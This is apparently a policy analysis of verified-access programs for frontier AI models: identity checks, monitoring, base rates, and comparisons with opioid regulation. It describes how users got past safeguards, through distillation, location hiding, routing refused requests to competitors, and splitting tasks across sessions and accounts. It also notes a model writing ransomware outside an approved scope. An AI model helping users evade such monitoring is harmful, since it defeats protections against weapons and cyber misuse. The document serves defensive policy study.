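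Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, also weakens access programs. In Anthropic's research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when few of the answers were about those subjects. The stronger model's safeguards do not carry over. Companies can therefore copy some of these abilities from public models without joining a verified access program, then release them with weaker restrictions.

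All the campaigns targeted generally available models, and Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Fable but gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. Its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. A lowered-refusal variant would be valuable to a company like Zhipu because it lacks the safeguards that made Fable unattractive.

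### Five cases in biology

Anthropic's September report also describes five people or groups whose use of Claude could have supported work on biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research was meant to make the mosquito-borne virus chikungunya more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but a military institute would have carried out the work.

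Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable. The platform hid their locations by sending traffic through the United States, and it used zero data retention so Anthropic would not store the content. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator returned within days, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through other companies that had zero data retention.

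In the second case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher also hid their location and used an anonymous email address. The classifiers on stronger models block such work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are much weaker. Anthropic judged that these models provided mostly clerical help with planning, data analysis and writing.

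The third user got much better help. This person used Claude Opus 5 through a reseller's account shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, the model wrote a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed the request because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

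The last two cases involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher built a collection of venom components and a system for designing new ones, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and other medicines. Some of the components could also cause paralysis. The second researcher redesigned toxins for a national research program and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. The classifiers let most of this work through by design because they are meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons. Anthropic banned both users for evading its regional restrictions.

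### What the biology cases imply for identity checks

Anthropic concludes that "trusted user programs" are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The cases support part of this argument. The text of the grant applications looked like ordinary science, and Anthropic became suspicious in the first case partly because of the link to a military institute. If a program had required users to name their institution, that information would have been available before anyone sent a request.

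Checking only identity and profession would have been much less useful, because these were real scientists. In some cases the concern was the institution or the state program behind them. OpenAI relies on approved institutions to supervise the users of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which works only if those institutions are trustworthy.

Even a scientist's sincere account of their work may be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons program that employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the program's overall purpose. A researcher in that position could honestly answer every question on an application form.

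Excluding entire countries or institutions would avoid some of these judgments, but it would also hinder ordinary research. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five published cases also show that people can evade a regional ban, sometimes within days of losing their accounts.

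### Why there are no known cases of Mythos misuse

Apart from Zhipu's attempt on Fable, none of the misuse cases in the September report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. In its cyber investigations, Anthropic found no malicious activity on either. This is consistent with the April leak, since the Discord group reportedly did nothing malicious with its access.

The absence of Mythos attacks from Anthropic's report is some evidence that none occurred. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases for the report, and an attack using Mythos would have been an obvious one to include. The company also has detailed logs for many customers, and it found plenty of misuse of its other models over the same period.

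But there was little time for misuse to occur or come to light. Mythos Preview was available for less than five of the nine months the report covers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and switched them off within days because of the government's order. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost it.

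The number of users was also small. Suppose 3,000 people had access to Mythos for five months, which is 1,250 person-years of use. If *r* is the yearly chance that any one of them causes a case of misuse, the chance of seeing no cases at all is:

**P(no cases) = e^(−1,250r)**

This chance stays above 5% until *r* reaches about 0.24%. So even if Anthropic detects every case, a record with no known misuse is compatible with a yearly risk more than twice the one in 1,000 used in the earlier examples. If it detects only half, the risk could be as high as 0.48%.

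If we count unauthorized access instead of misuse, there is one publicly reported case, the April leak, which gives a rate of 0.08% per person-year. With only one case, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.002% and 0.45%. The figure of 3,000 customers is also a guess, based on Lindner's "thousands", and the contractor was not one of the customers he was counting.

Insider cases can also take years to surface, as David Kwiatkowski's thefts from hospitals did. If an approved Mythos user had started selling the model's answers in July, a report covering activity up to August could easily have missed it, especially if the user's employer had zero data retention.

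Attackers may also have had little need for Mythos. The Chinese-speaking group with the two undergraduates used weaker Claude models to search network equipment for flaws, and one of its automated systems flagged more than a dozen possible, previously unknown vulnerabilities in a month. An attacker who can do that with an ordinary account has less reason to risk stealing a verified one.

People disagree about how much Mythos would add. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems in hours. Warner said he had learned this from the head of the National Security Agency. More than 100 security experts and company leaders told the government that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and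 exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking the government to restore access, so they had a reason to play down the danger. Both statements could be true, since other models might also be able to break into those systems.

Anthropic's later reports should provide a better test, because in October 2026 the company opened Mythos to individuals and to many more organizations through Defense Access. More people could now leak it, and thieves have more accounts to target.

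## What monitoring of verified AI users can detect

A developer can monitor what users do after admitting them. Monitoring matters most against dishonest insiders and stolen logins, because the entry check stops neither. Its two main limits are that some customers' contracts prevent the developer from seeing their conversations, and that when bad actors are rare, most of the users a detector flags are honest.

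### What a developer can observe

A developer's records can cover what a customer asks for and how the account behaves. The examples below are illustrative.

| Record | Possible sign of misuse | Possible innocent reason | Requires reading content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Requests to attack a named company | The company hired the tester | Yes |
| Answers | An exploit combined with code that hides it | A realistic red-team exercise | Yes |
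| Tool use | An AI agent connects to unfamiliar systems | The client widened the test | Usually |
| Logins | Two countries within an hour | The user's network hides their location | No |
| Volume and timing | A surge in the user's last week at a job | The user is finishing a project | No |
| Payment | Many accounts use the same card | An employer pays for its staff | No |
| Approved purpose | A biology customer starts writing malware | The laboratory is testing its own defenses | Yes |

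OpenAI monitors use of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its restricted biology model, through safety classifiers, indicators for the account or organization, information from the customer and, where available, review by specialists. It looks for weapons work, malicious cyber activity, unauthorized access and use that doesn't fit the customer's approved purpose. OpenAI can then ask the customer for information, monitor the account more closely, narrow its access or revoke it. The model has no real-time blocking, so these steps could not stop an individual harmful answer, but they could cut short a project that takes months.

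Providers can monitor account behavior without reading conversations, which makes it easier to protect privacy. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose this approach for databases of dangerous biological data. A provider could look for sudden increases in downloads, access from an unexpected country, or suspicious downloads shortly before a user leaves an employer. They warn that providers lack good records of normal behavior, which leads to false alarms. AI developers probably have the same problem, since their access programs are less than a year old.

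A developer can detect departures from an approved purpose only if it has defined that purpose precisely. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that ties every test scenario to a written role, with a permitted scope and a list of prohibitions. A customer-support agent, for example, may answer questions about orders but may not run code. "Authorized penetration testing" is a weak standard for detecting misuse unless the developer also knows which systems the customer may test.

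Written limits also need software to enforce them. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ransomware for him even though his approval under Anthropic's program excluded it. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the program with three tiers.

### Thirty days of records, with exceptions

Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule, in force since June 9, 2026, covers all its Mythos-class models, including Fable. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Any single attempt might look like an odd request, but the series reveals the attack.

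By default, no Anthropic employee can read these conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*.

A thirty-day retention period is long enough to catch a burst of attempts but may be too short for a slow project. If a user obtains one harmless-looking component a month for six months, Anthropic will have deleted most of the early conversations before the pattern emerges, unless its systems flagged them.

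A developer that deletes the text of each session can still do some monitoring if it keeps a short label for the session. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for some customers with zero data retention, so it can notice an account that repeatedly triggers them. But those results record only what the classifiers recognized at the time. If Anthropic later learns about a new method of attack, it cannot search these customers' past sessions for it, because it did not store the text.

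The Cyber Verification Program requires data retention by default, but some members are exempt. An organization with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use all the program's models with zero data retention for its internal work. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the Fable exemption as a temporary option for eligible customers that Anthropic may withdraw in response to misuse. Real-time classifiers still screen these customers' requests, but the program relaxes the cyber classifiers for approved users, so they offer less protection than on the public models.

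Cloud platforms add further exceptions. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards became available, Anthropic limited the program on Amazon Bedrock to organizations with a retention exemption, because Bedrock did not support human review of flags. Anthropic had trusted these customers enough to exempt them, but it was least able to examine their activity. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

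### When customers review the warnings

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which monitors data that stays in the customer's own cloud account, entered public beta in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

The customer encrypts the data with its own keys. When the automated systems find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers for the customer's security staff. The staff can then look up the original conversations in their own records. On Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data stays within its environment.

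There are good reasons to let customers do the human review, even though a dishonest firm would then be reviewing its own misuse. Anthropic found that many regulated companies have strict rules about who may see legal, financial or medical information, and already have staff cleared to see it. Those staff may also know whether a client authorized a test, which Anthropic usually can't tell from the conversation.

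OpenAI has a similar system called Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August and planned to introduce from September. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to restrict the customer. A customer that objects can share the relevant conversations as part of an appeal.

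This gives OpenAI a way to act when a customer ignores a warning. Anthropic says its own flags go directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there". But OpenAI would have to make some decisions with very little evidence. A severe alert about exploit writing could describe a criminal or a penetration tester doing the job OpenAI approved, and OpenAI couldn't tell which from the alert's category or severity.

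### Why most flagged users would be honest

Suppose a program has 10,000 verified users, of whom 10 (0.1%) are bad actors. A detector that catches 90% of the bad actors and wrongly flags 1% of the honest users would flag 9 bad actors and about 100 honest users, so only about 8% of the flagged users would be bad actors.

The general formula is:

**Share of flagged users who are bad = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)**

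Here *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of bad actors the detector catches, and *f* is the share of honest users it wrongly flags. In the example, this gives 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3%.

If the developer runs a second, independent check with the same error rates on everyone the detector flagged, it confirms on average 8.1 of the 9 bad actors and wrongly confirms one of the 100 honest users. About 89% of the users who fail both checks are bad actors. But almost two of the ten bad actors now escape, compared with one before.

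The results depend heavily on the base rate, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published for its program.

| Bad actors among 10,000 users | Share of flagged users who are bad after one check | Share after two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 45% |
| 10 | 8% | 89% |
| 100 | 48% | 99% |

Better admission checks make each later flag less reliable, because fewer bad actors remain to be found. If stricter admission cut the number of bad actors from 100 to 10, the program would be safer, and the detector would miss one of them instead of ten. But the share of flags that are correct would fall from about half to one in 12.

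An 8% chance of guilt justifies a closer look but not an automatic ban. A large developer could review 109 people, but the workload grows if the detector runs repeatedly. If it ran every month and its errors were independent each time, it would wrongly flag about 11% of honest users, or more than 1,100 people, at least once in a year.

Combining software with expert judgment can help developers decide whom to review first. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a method that looks for unusual activity by a security product's users and adds risk ratings based on experts' knowledge. The method was ten times more effective at finding abuse. If this means ten times as many abusers for each account reviewed, a program in which 0.1% of users are abusers would find one per 100 reviews instead of one per 1,000. This would save investigators a great deal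 of time, but 99 of every 100 users they reviewed would still be honest.

### Why the second check may repeat the first one's mistakes

The 89% figure assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, meaning that an honest user who fails the first check is no more likely than any other honest user to be flagged by the second.

A second review is doubtful as a way to correct a detector's mistakes when honest and dishonest experts make the same requests. Suppose a detector flags a penetration tester for writing an exploit that gets past a client's login page. A second AI model or a human reviewer then reads the same conversation. If the client's permission is in a contract that neither the detector nor the reviewer has seen, the reviewer is likely to make the same mistake.

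| Honest users flagged by the first check whom the second also flags | Share of users failing both checks who are bad |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 89% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 14% |

In the table, the second check's detection rate is fixed at 90%. If the second check repeats half of the first check's false alarms, using both checks is only slightly better than using one.

A better second check would use evidence from outside the conversation, such as confirmation from the client or employer, or the link to a military institute in one of Anthropic's biology cases. Login data is also fairly independent of the conversation's content, but it is better at showing that someone else is using an account than at showing the owner's intent.

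### Tests of misuse spread across sessions

In a campaign that Anthropic described in 2025, attackers targeted about 30 victims and split the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much it helps an attacker to split a harmful task into smaller requests. They tested nine models on two tasks, one involving phishing and the other a weapon, and made 1,080 attempts. The success rate was 18.7% when the attacker asked for everything at once, 26% when the attacker made the requests one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when the attacker used a separate session for each part. Splitting made little difference for two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

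The proposed detector keeps a list of the potentially harmful components each user has obtained. It flags the user once the list contains a chosen share of the components needed for a known type of attack. Harmless sessions leave the list unchanged, so they cannot dilute the evidence. The detector also ignores the user's stated reasons, so a convincing cover story doesn't prevent a flag.

This approach could wrongly flag verified professionals. A firm that runs phishing tests for its clients legitimately needs a fake login page, a persuasive email and a way to send it. Over time, its list would look much like a criminal's. Because the list never shrinks, long-standing customers would be the most likely to trigger a false alarm.

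Isak and Dressman evaluated detectors on 336 scenarios, a balanced mix of ordinary chatbot conversations and attempted attacks. In a real program, attacks would be far rarer, and honest experts' requests would look much more like attacks than ordinary conversations do. The researchers also assumed that each attacker used only one account.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an earlier benchmark, likewise found that a monitor that looks at a user's conversations together reduced misuse, but that attackers who split up their tasks could still often get past it.

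### Tests of misuse spread across accounts

Misuse is harder to detect when an attacker uses several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a weaker AI model divided difficult hacking exercises among sessions of a stronger one, and no session was given the full objective. The weaker model solved none of the exercises with a standard setup, but solved 36.7% to 40% when it could direct the stronger model.

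A standard monitor, which examines one session at a time, caught nearly all attacks that split up a task but kept all the parts in a single session. At modest false-positive rates, it caught only 20% of the attacks that spread the parts across accounts. On average, it caught the single-session attacks while they were still gaining access, but the attacks spread across accounts could complete almost the entire exploit before detection.

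The researchers then built a monitor that works across accounts:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. Software groups the request with similar ones from other accounts.
3. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reviews the related requests together.
4. The model allows or refuses the new request.

This monitor caught attacks after about 30% fewer attacker steps than the standard one. It added almost no delay to about 99% of traffic, because only a small share of requests needed the full review. The researchers improved the system during a two-month exercise in which testers who knew how it worked tried to defeat it.

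The advantage narrowed as honest traffic grew. The simulations had 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so about 9% or 1% of conversations were harmful. Harmful conversations could be much rarer in a program where only 0.1% of users are bad actors.

The researchers treated all the hacking exercises as prohibited and used ordinary coding and web tasks as the harmless traffic. In a verified access program such as Anthropic's Red Team Access tier, writing exploits is normal work. A monitor there would have to distinguish permitted exploits from criminal ones, which is another reason to expect worse results.

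Monitoring many users would also produce many false alarms. The standard monitor caught essentially all single-session attacks at a false-positive rate of 5% per session. If 10,000 honest users each had one session a day, that rate would produce 500 false alarms daily.

Even a monitor that understands every request perfectly may not be able to tell who is behind them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) compares one group that pools its answers with several unrelated users who together send the same stream of requests. A monitor cannot distinguish the two cases from the content alone. Detection also depends on how common misuse is and how closely it resembles normal traffic.

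Identity checks can make it harder for an attacker to spread work across many accounts. An attacker may be able to open thousands of ordinary accounts, but each new verified account requires another real person or registered business. Developers can also examine all the accounts at one organization together. An attacker with enough stolen logins or willing accomplices could still spread out the work, but it would be more expensive.

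### What content and quantity each reveal

Drug regulators mainly see quantity. That was enough to make the pharmacy in Kermit stand out, but it would not reveal a doctor who wrote a normal number of unjustified prescriptions. An AI developer can usually see content as well as quantity.

| Route of leakage | What content can reveal | What quantity and account behavior can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| False applicant | Requests that don't fit the claimed profession | Several applicants who share a device or payment card |
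| Dishonest insider | A stated criminal aim, or a target outside the approved scope | A sudden surge in use, but not a few extra requests |
| Stolen or resold credential | An abrupt change of language or subject | New locations, unusual hours and heavier use |
| Honest user, output passed on | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

Monitoring the content of requests is most useful when misuse differs from the customer's normal work. A bank employee who suddenly asks how to break into a hospital would stand out, but a penetration tester who attacks one extra company might not, unless the developer could check the target with the tester's client. Hospital software does a similar check when it compares missing doses with patients' records. Monitoring the amount of use is better for detecting resale, although a seller can keep total use within a normal range by serving fewer buyers.

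Neither view helps much once an honest user passes an answer to someone else. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hiding unique identifiers in sensitive datasets so that investigators can trace a leaked copy to its source. Developers might try to mark exploit code the same way, but an attacker could rewrite the code to remove the mark. Making marks survive editing is already a technical problem for biological data. The mark would also help only after someone had recovered the leaked copy.

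### What an outside audit would add

Developers can't count the bad actors they have missed, and auditing a random sample of unflagged users would be an inefficient way to estimate how many there are. In the earlier example, the first check leaves 9,891 users unflagged, and only one of them is a bad actor. An auditor who examined 500 of those users at random would have about a 5% chance of including that person.

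Auditors could learn more by creating test accounts and simulating misuse in a controlled environment, without warning the staff who handle the flags. If they ran 50 tests and the monitor caught 45, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. The tests should include gradual misuse by approved users as well as obvious attacks, because a rate measured only on obvious attacks would be a poor guide to how often the monitor catches approved users who misuse their access.

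To measure false alarms, auditors would also need to find out which flagged users were honest. Auditors who only reread the conversations could repeat the original reviewer's errors, so they would sometimes need contracts or confirmation from clients. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, they would need the customer's permission to see the stored conversations.

Technical records could make these audits more trustworthy. Anthropic's tamper-proof log would help an auditor check when the company's reviewers had opened customer data. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads work on this kind of infrastructure at OpenAI, argues that encryption and remote attestation can provide auditable guarantees about how companies process data. Remote attestation lets outsiders verify what software is running on a machine. It could confirm that a developer is running the monitor it describes,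 but someone would still have to test whether the monitor works.

### What a shared list of revoked users would add

If Anthropic removed someone for misuse, a shared list could stop them from joining OpenAI's program the next day. The list would be most useful against people who move between employers or developers, as David Kwiatkowski moved between hospitals, but it would miss anyone who had never been caught.

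Developers should be careful about whom they add to a shared list. In the base-rate calculation, if a company listed everyone its single check flagged, about 92% of the names would belong to honest users. Other developers might then exclude them too, so they could lose access across the industry because of one company's mistake. Two independent checks would reduce the share of honest users to about 11%, which is still high for a list that could affect people's careers.

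Developers should list only people whose misuse they have confirmed with evidence from outside the conversation. Each entry should give the reason and an expiry date, and users should be able to see and challenge it. A missing security key or a failed application should not put anyone on the list.

Developers would need to compare current use with one another to catch a user who splits one task among their models. Drug suppliers can make this kind of comparison with the DEA's lookup tool. Bloomfield and colleagues describe federated learning, in which institutions train a shared detection model without pooling their raw data. This could help developers recognize rare patterns of misuse that other companies have already seen, but it would not reveal that accounts at different companies belong to the same person.

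## What tightening access did to misuse and to legitimate users

When US authorities tightened access to prescription opioids, some kinds of misuse fell, but some users moved to heroin and some patients in pain lost their treatment. Researchers have measured these effects by comparing states, periods and patients. The evidence on restricting access to AI is thinner and consists mostly of model tests and developers' own figures.

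### Fewer deaths after Florida closed its pill mills

Florida began requiring pain clinics to register with the state in 2010, and in 2011 it barred most doctors from dispensing opioids themselves. Over the same period, police and federal agents shut down clinics such as American Pain. *Opioid Overdose Deaths and Florida's Crackdown on Pill Mills* (Kennedy-Hendricks, Richey and colleagues, 2016) compared overdose deaths in Florida with those in North Carolina from 2003 to 2012.

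The researchers used North Carolina's trend to estimate what would have happened in Florida without the crackdown. Florida's death rate from prescription opioids was 0.6 per 100,000 people below that estimate in 2010, 1.8 below it in 2011 and 3.0 below it in 2012. This adds up to about 1,029 fewer deaths in 34 months. Heroin deaths in Florida did not rise relative to North Carolina's.

The study's main weakness is its reliance on a single comparison state. Anything else that affected Florida differently after 2010 would look like an effect of the crackdown. The study also counted deaths only in those two states, although many of the pill mills' customers came from Kentucky and Tennessee. If some of those customers stopped misusing opioids and others switched to heroin, the Florida figures would include neither change.

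### Monitoring databases worked when doctors had to use them

Most states had a prescription monitoring database by the early 2010s, but few doctors looked at it. Some states then required doctors to check a patient's history before prescribing. In *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, Buchmueller and Carey (2018) compared changes in opioid use between states with and without this requirement. They used claims from Medicare's drug benefit, which covers older and disabled people.

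Requiring doctors to check prescription databases reduced the share of opioid users with five or more prescribers by about 8%, and the share with five or more pharmacies by about 15%. The databases had no measurable effect when checking was optional. The requirement also worked better when it covered patients in general than when it covered only those whom doctors already suspected.

These effects are modest. Of every 100 patients who would have used five or more prescribers, about 92 still did. Medicare claims leave out prescriptions that patients paid for in cash, so the true fall could be smaller. Having several prescribers is also only a rough sign of misuse. Kim (2021) studied deaths instead and found that heroin deaths rose after states imposed the duty.

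### Heroin deaths after OxyContin changed

In August 2010, the manufacturer of OxyContin, a long-acting form of oxycodone, replaced it with a tablet that was much harder to crush for snorting or injecting. Because this changed the product rather than who could get it, the closest AI counterpart is a stricter safety classifier on a public model, not an identity check. The episode is still useful evidence about what people do when a drug they misuse becomes less attractive.

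*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. In the first group, OxyContin misuse fell more and heroin deaths rose more. The paper estimated that the new tablet could explain as much as 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths in the following years. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) used a different method and found no fall in total opioid deaths, because heroin deaths rose by as much as prescription opioid deaths fell.

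Both studies assume that, without the new tablet, heroin deaths would have followed similar paths in the different areas. Heroin suppliers may have been expanding into the high-misuse states anyway. But the rise began almost immediately after the tablet arrived, which makes a coincidence less likely.

The Florida and OxyContin results may be consistent. Florida closed businesses that drew customers from across the eastern United States, while the new tablet affected people wherever they lived, including in places where heroin was cheap and easy to find. The Florida study also ended in 2012, when heroin deaths had only begun to rise.

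### Patients who lost their opioids

Many doctors responded to the crisis by reducing doses or refusing to treat people who took opioids. Agnoli, Xing and colleagues (2021) studied 113,618 US patients who had taken a stable, fairly high dose for at least a year. After a dose reduction of 15% or more, patients had 9.3 episodes of overdose or withdrawal per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among patients whose dose stayed the same. Mental health crises were more than twice as common. Some doctors may have cut the dose because a patient was already doing badly, so the reduction may not have caused the whole difference.

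Other patients had trouble finding a doctor. Lagisetty, Healy and colleagues (2019) had callers contact 194 primary care clinics in Michigan, posing as patients who took opioids for long-term pain. The callers did nothing to suggest misuse, but about 41% of the clinics said they would not accept them.

Supporters of tighter opioid supply reply that it protects people who have not yet started taking opioids. Emergency departments, where patients rarely choose their doctor, provide good evidence for this. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared Medicare patients treated by frequent and infrequent opioid prescribers in the same hospital. Of those who saw a frequent prescriber, 1.51% became long-term users within a year, compared with 1.16% of the others. This is about one extra long-term user for every 48 extra patients given an opioid, although long-term use is not the same as addiction.

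Both sides can be right because they are talking about different people. Prescribing less to new patients prevents some from becoming dependent, while taking opioids away from people who already depend on them can be dangerous. The same distinction applies to AI in a milder form, since a company that builds its security work around a model is harmed more by a sudden suspension, like the one in June 2026, than by never having had it.

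### What attackers can use instead

In AI, the substitute comparable to heroin is an open-weight model. Users can remove its safeguards, and no developer can monitor its use or withdraw it. Unlike heroin, it is usually weaker than the product it replaces, so the effect of restricting access depends on how much weaker it is.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models on the same attack tasks. It finds that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Running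 GLM-5.2 on the network attack cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched.

The research group Epoch AI has a more recent estimate. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the newer GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this does not show that the gap has widened since the summer.

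A single figure in months can also understate the gap on the hardest tasks. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). They switched off the safeguards of the closed models they compared it with, so the test is close to comparing Kimi K3 with leaked lowered-refusal variants of those models.

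| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Exploits that let an attacker run any code, out of 41 flaws | No figure | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts, so it could help someone attack a small, poorly defended network. But it could not write any exploits of the most serious kind, which the closed models managed about half the time. A leaked variant would therefore have given an attacker an ability to write such exploits that no open-weight model could match in July.

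Closed models have improved since then. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

### Biology has weaker evidence and easier refusals to avoid

There is less evidence about the gap in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks it was given. Across all subjects, Epoch AI put open models' lag at about four months in May 2026.

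*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 risky biology questions. Refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The highest rate among open-weight models was 47.1%, for OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B.

Marshall and colleagues also tested "model shopping", in which a person refused by one model asks another. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 questions, and the six most helpful models together answered only 388. Switching between closed models also got around some refusals. Three closed models together answered about 60% of the questions, and adding a fourth, Claude Opus 4.8, did not increase that share.

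These figures measure how readily the models answer. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, and an old, permissive model may give bad advice. They also cite a randomized trial in which models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve beginners' overall performance in virology laboratory work. Few people in either group finished the whole procedure, so the trial could have missed a real benefit. Restricting access in biology matters most for capabilities that these permissive models lack.

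### A gate protects only while the gap lasts

Suppose a developer restricts a new capability, and an open-weight model matches it *L* months later. If access leaks after *t* months, the leak gives outsiders a head start of:

**Extra months of access = L − t, or zero if t is greater than L**

With a gap of six and a half months, a leak on launch day gives away the entire lead. The Discord group that used Mythos Preview reportedly gained access on the day it was announced. A leak five months later would give away only a month and a half of the lead, and a leak after eight months would give outsiders nothing new. Restricting access can still be worthwhile because every new model opens a new gap, so at any given time the program protects roughly the latest half-year of progress.

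AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. Defenders can use a restricted model to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar one, so an access restriction that eventually becomes useless may still have prevented attacks. The benefit depends on what defenders do in the meantime, so a six-month head start will not protect a company that takes a year to install a fix.

The same gap limits how long a restriction is worth keeping. Once a free open-weight model can do the same work, a determined attacker no longer needs the restricted one, but honest customers who prefer a hosted service still have to apply for it. Developers should therefore review the restriction on each skill as open-weight models improve. In the July results, these models were closer to matching restricted ones at helping to find a way through a weak network than at helping with the most serious exploits.

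The gap may change. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Distillation from closed models could shorten the gap, while a shortage of computing power could lengthen it.

Tightening access could also lead some people who are refused by a hosted model to misuse an open-weight model on a private computer instead, where the help is weaker but nobody monitors its use. This is mainly a problem when the refusal withholds little of value, because the developer then loses a chance to notice the person for little benefit.

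### What the 85% and 60% figures measure

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this as a deliberate choice to avoid delaying the model for weeks or months while the company improved the classifier. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier sent users with biology questions to a weaker model about 85% less often.

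The improvement mostly helped patients, students and doctors, who ask about symptoms, laboratory results and basic biology. The figure is relative, and Anthropic did not publish how many harmless questions either classifier blocked. If the old classifier had blocked 1,000 a day, the new one would still block about 150.

The cybersecurity figure followed in September with Fable 5.1, when Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. This part of the drop helps people who do that work, but it does not mean that the classifier has become more accurate.

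Those people had complained from the start. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO in June that Fable 5 rerouted his routine work on incident response and basic forensics. In September, Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). A developer whose filters are too strict can lose honest customers to rivals, which gives it a commercial reason to loosen them.

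Anthropic said that even after the changes, Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, because the stronger model justified a wider safety margin.

### Stricter need not mean less useful

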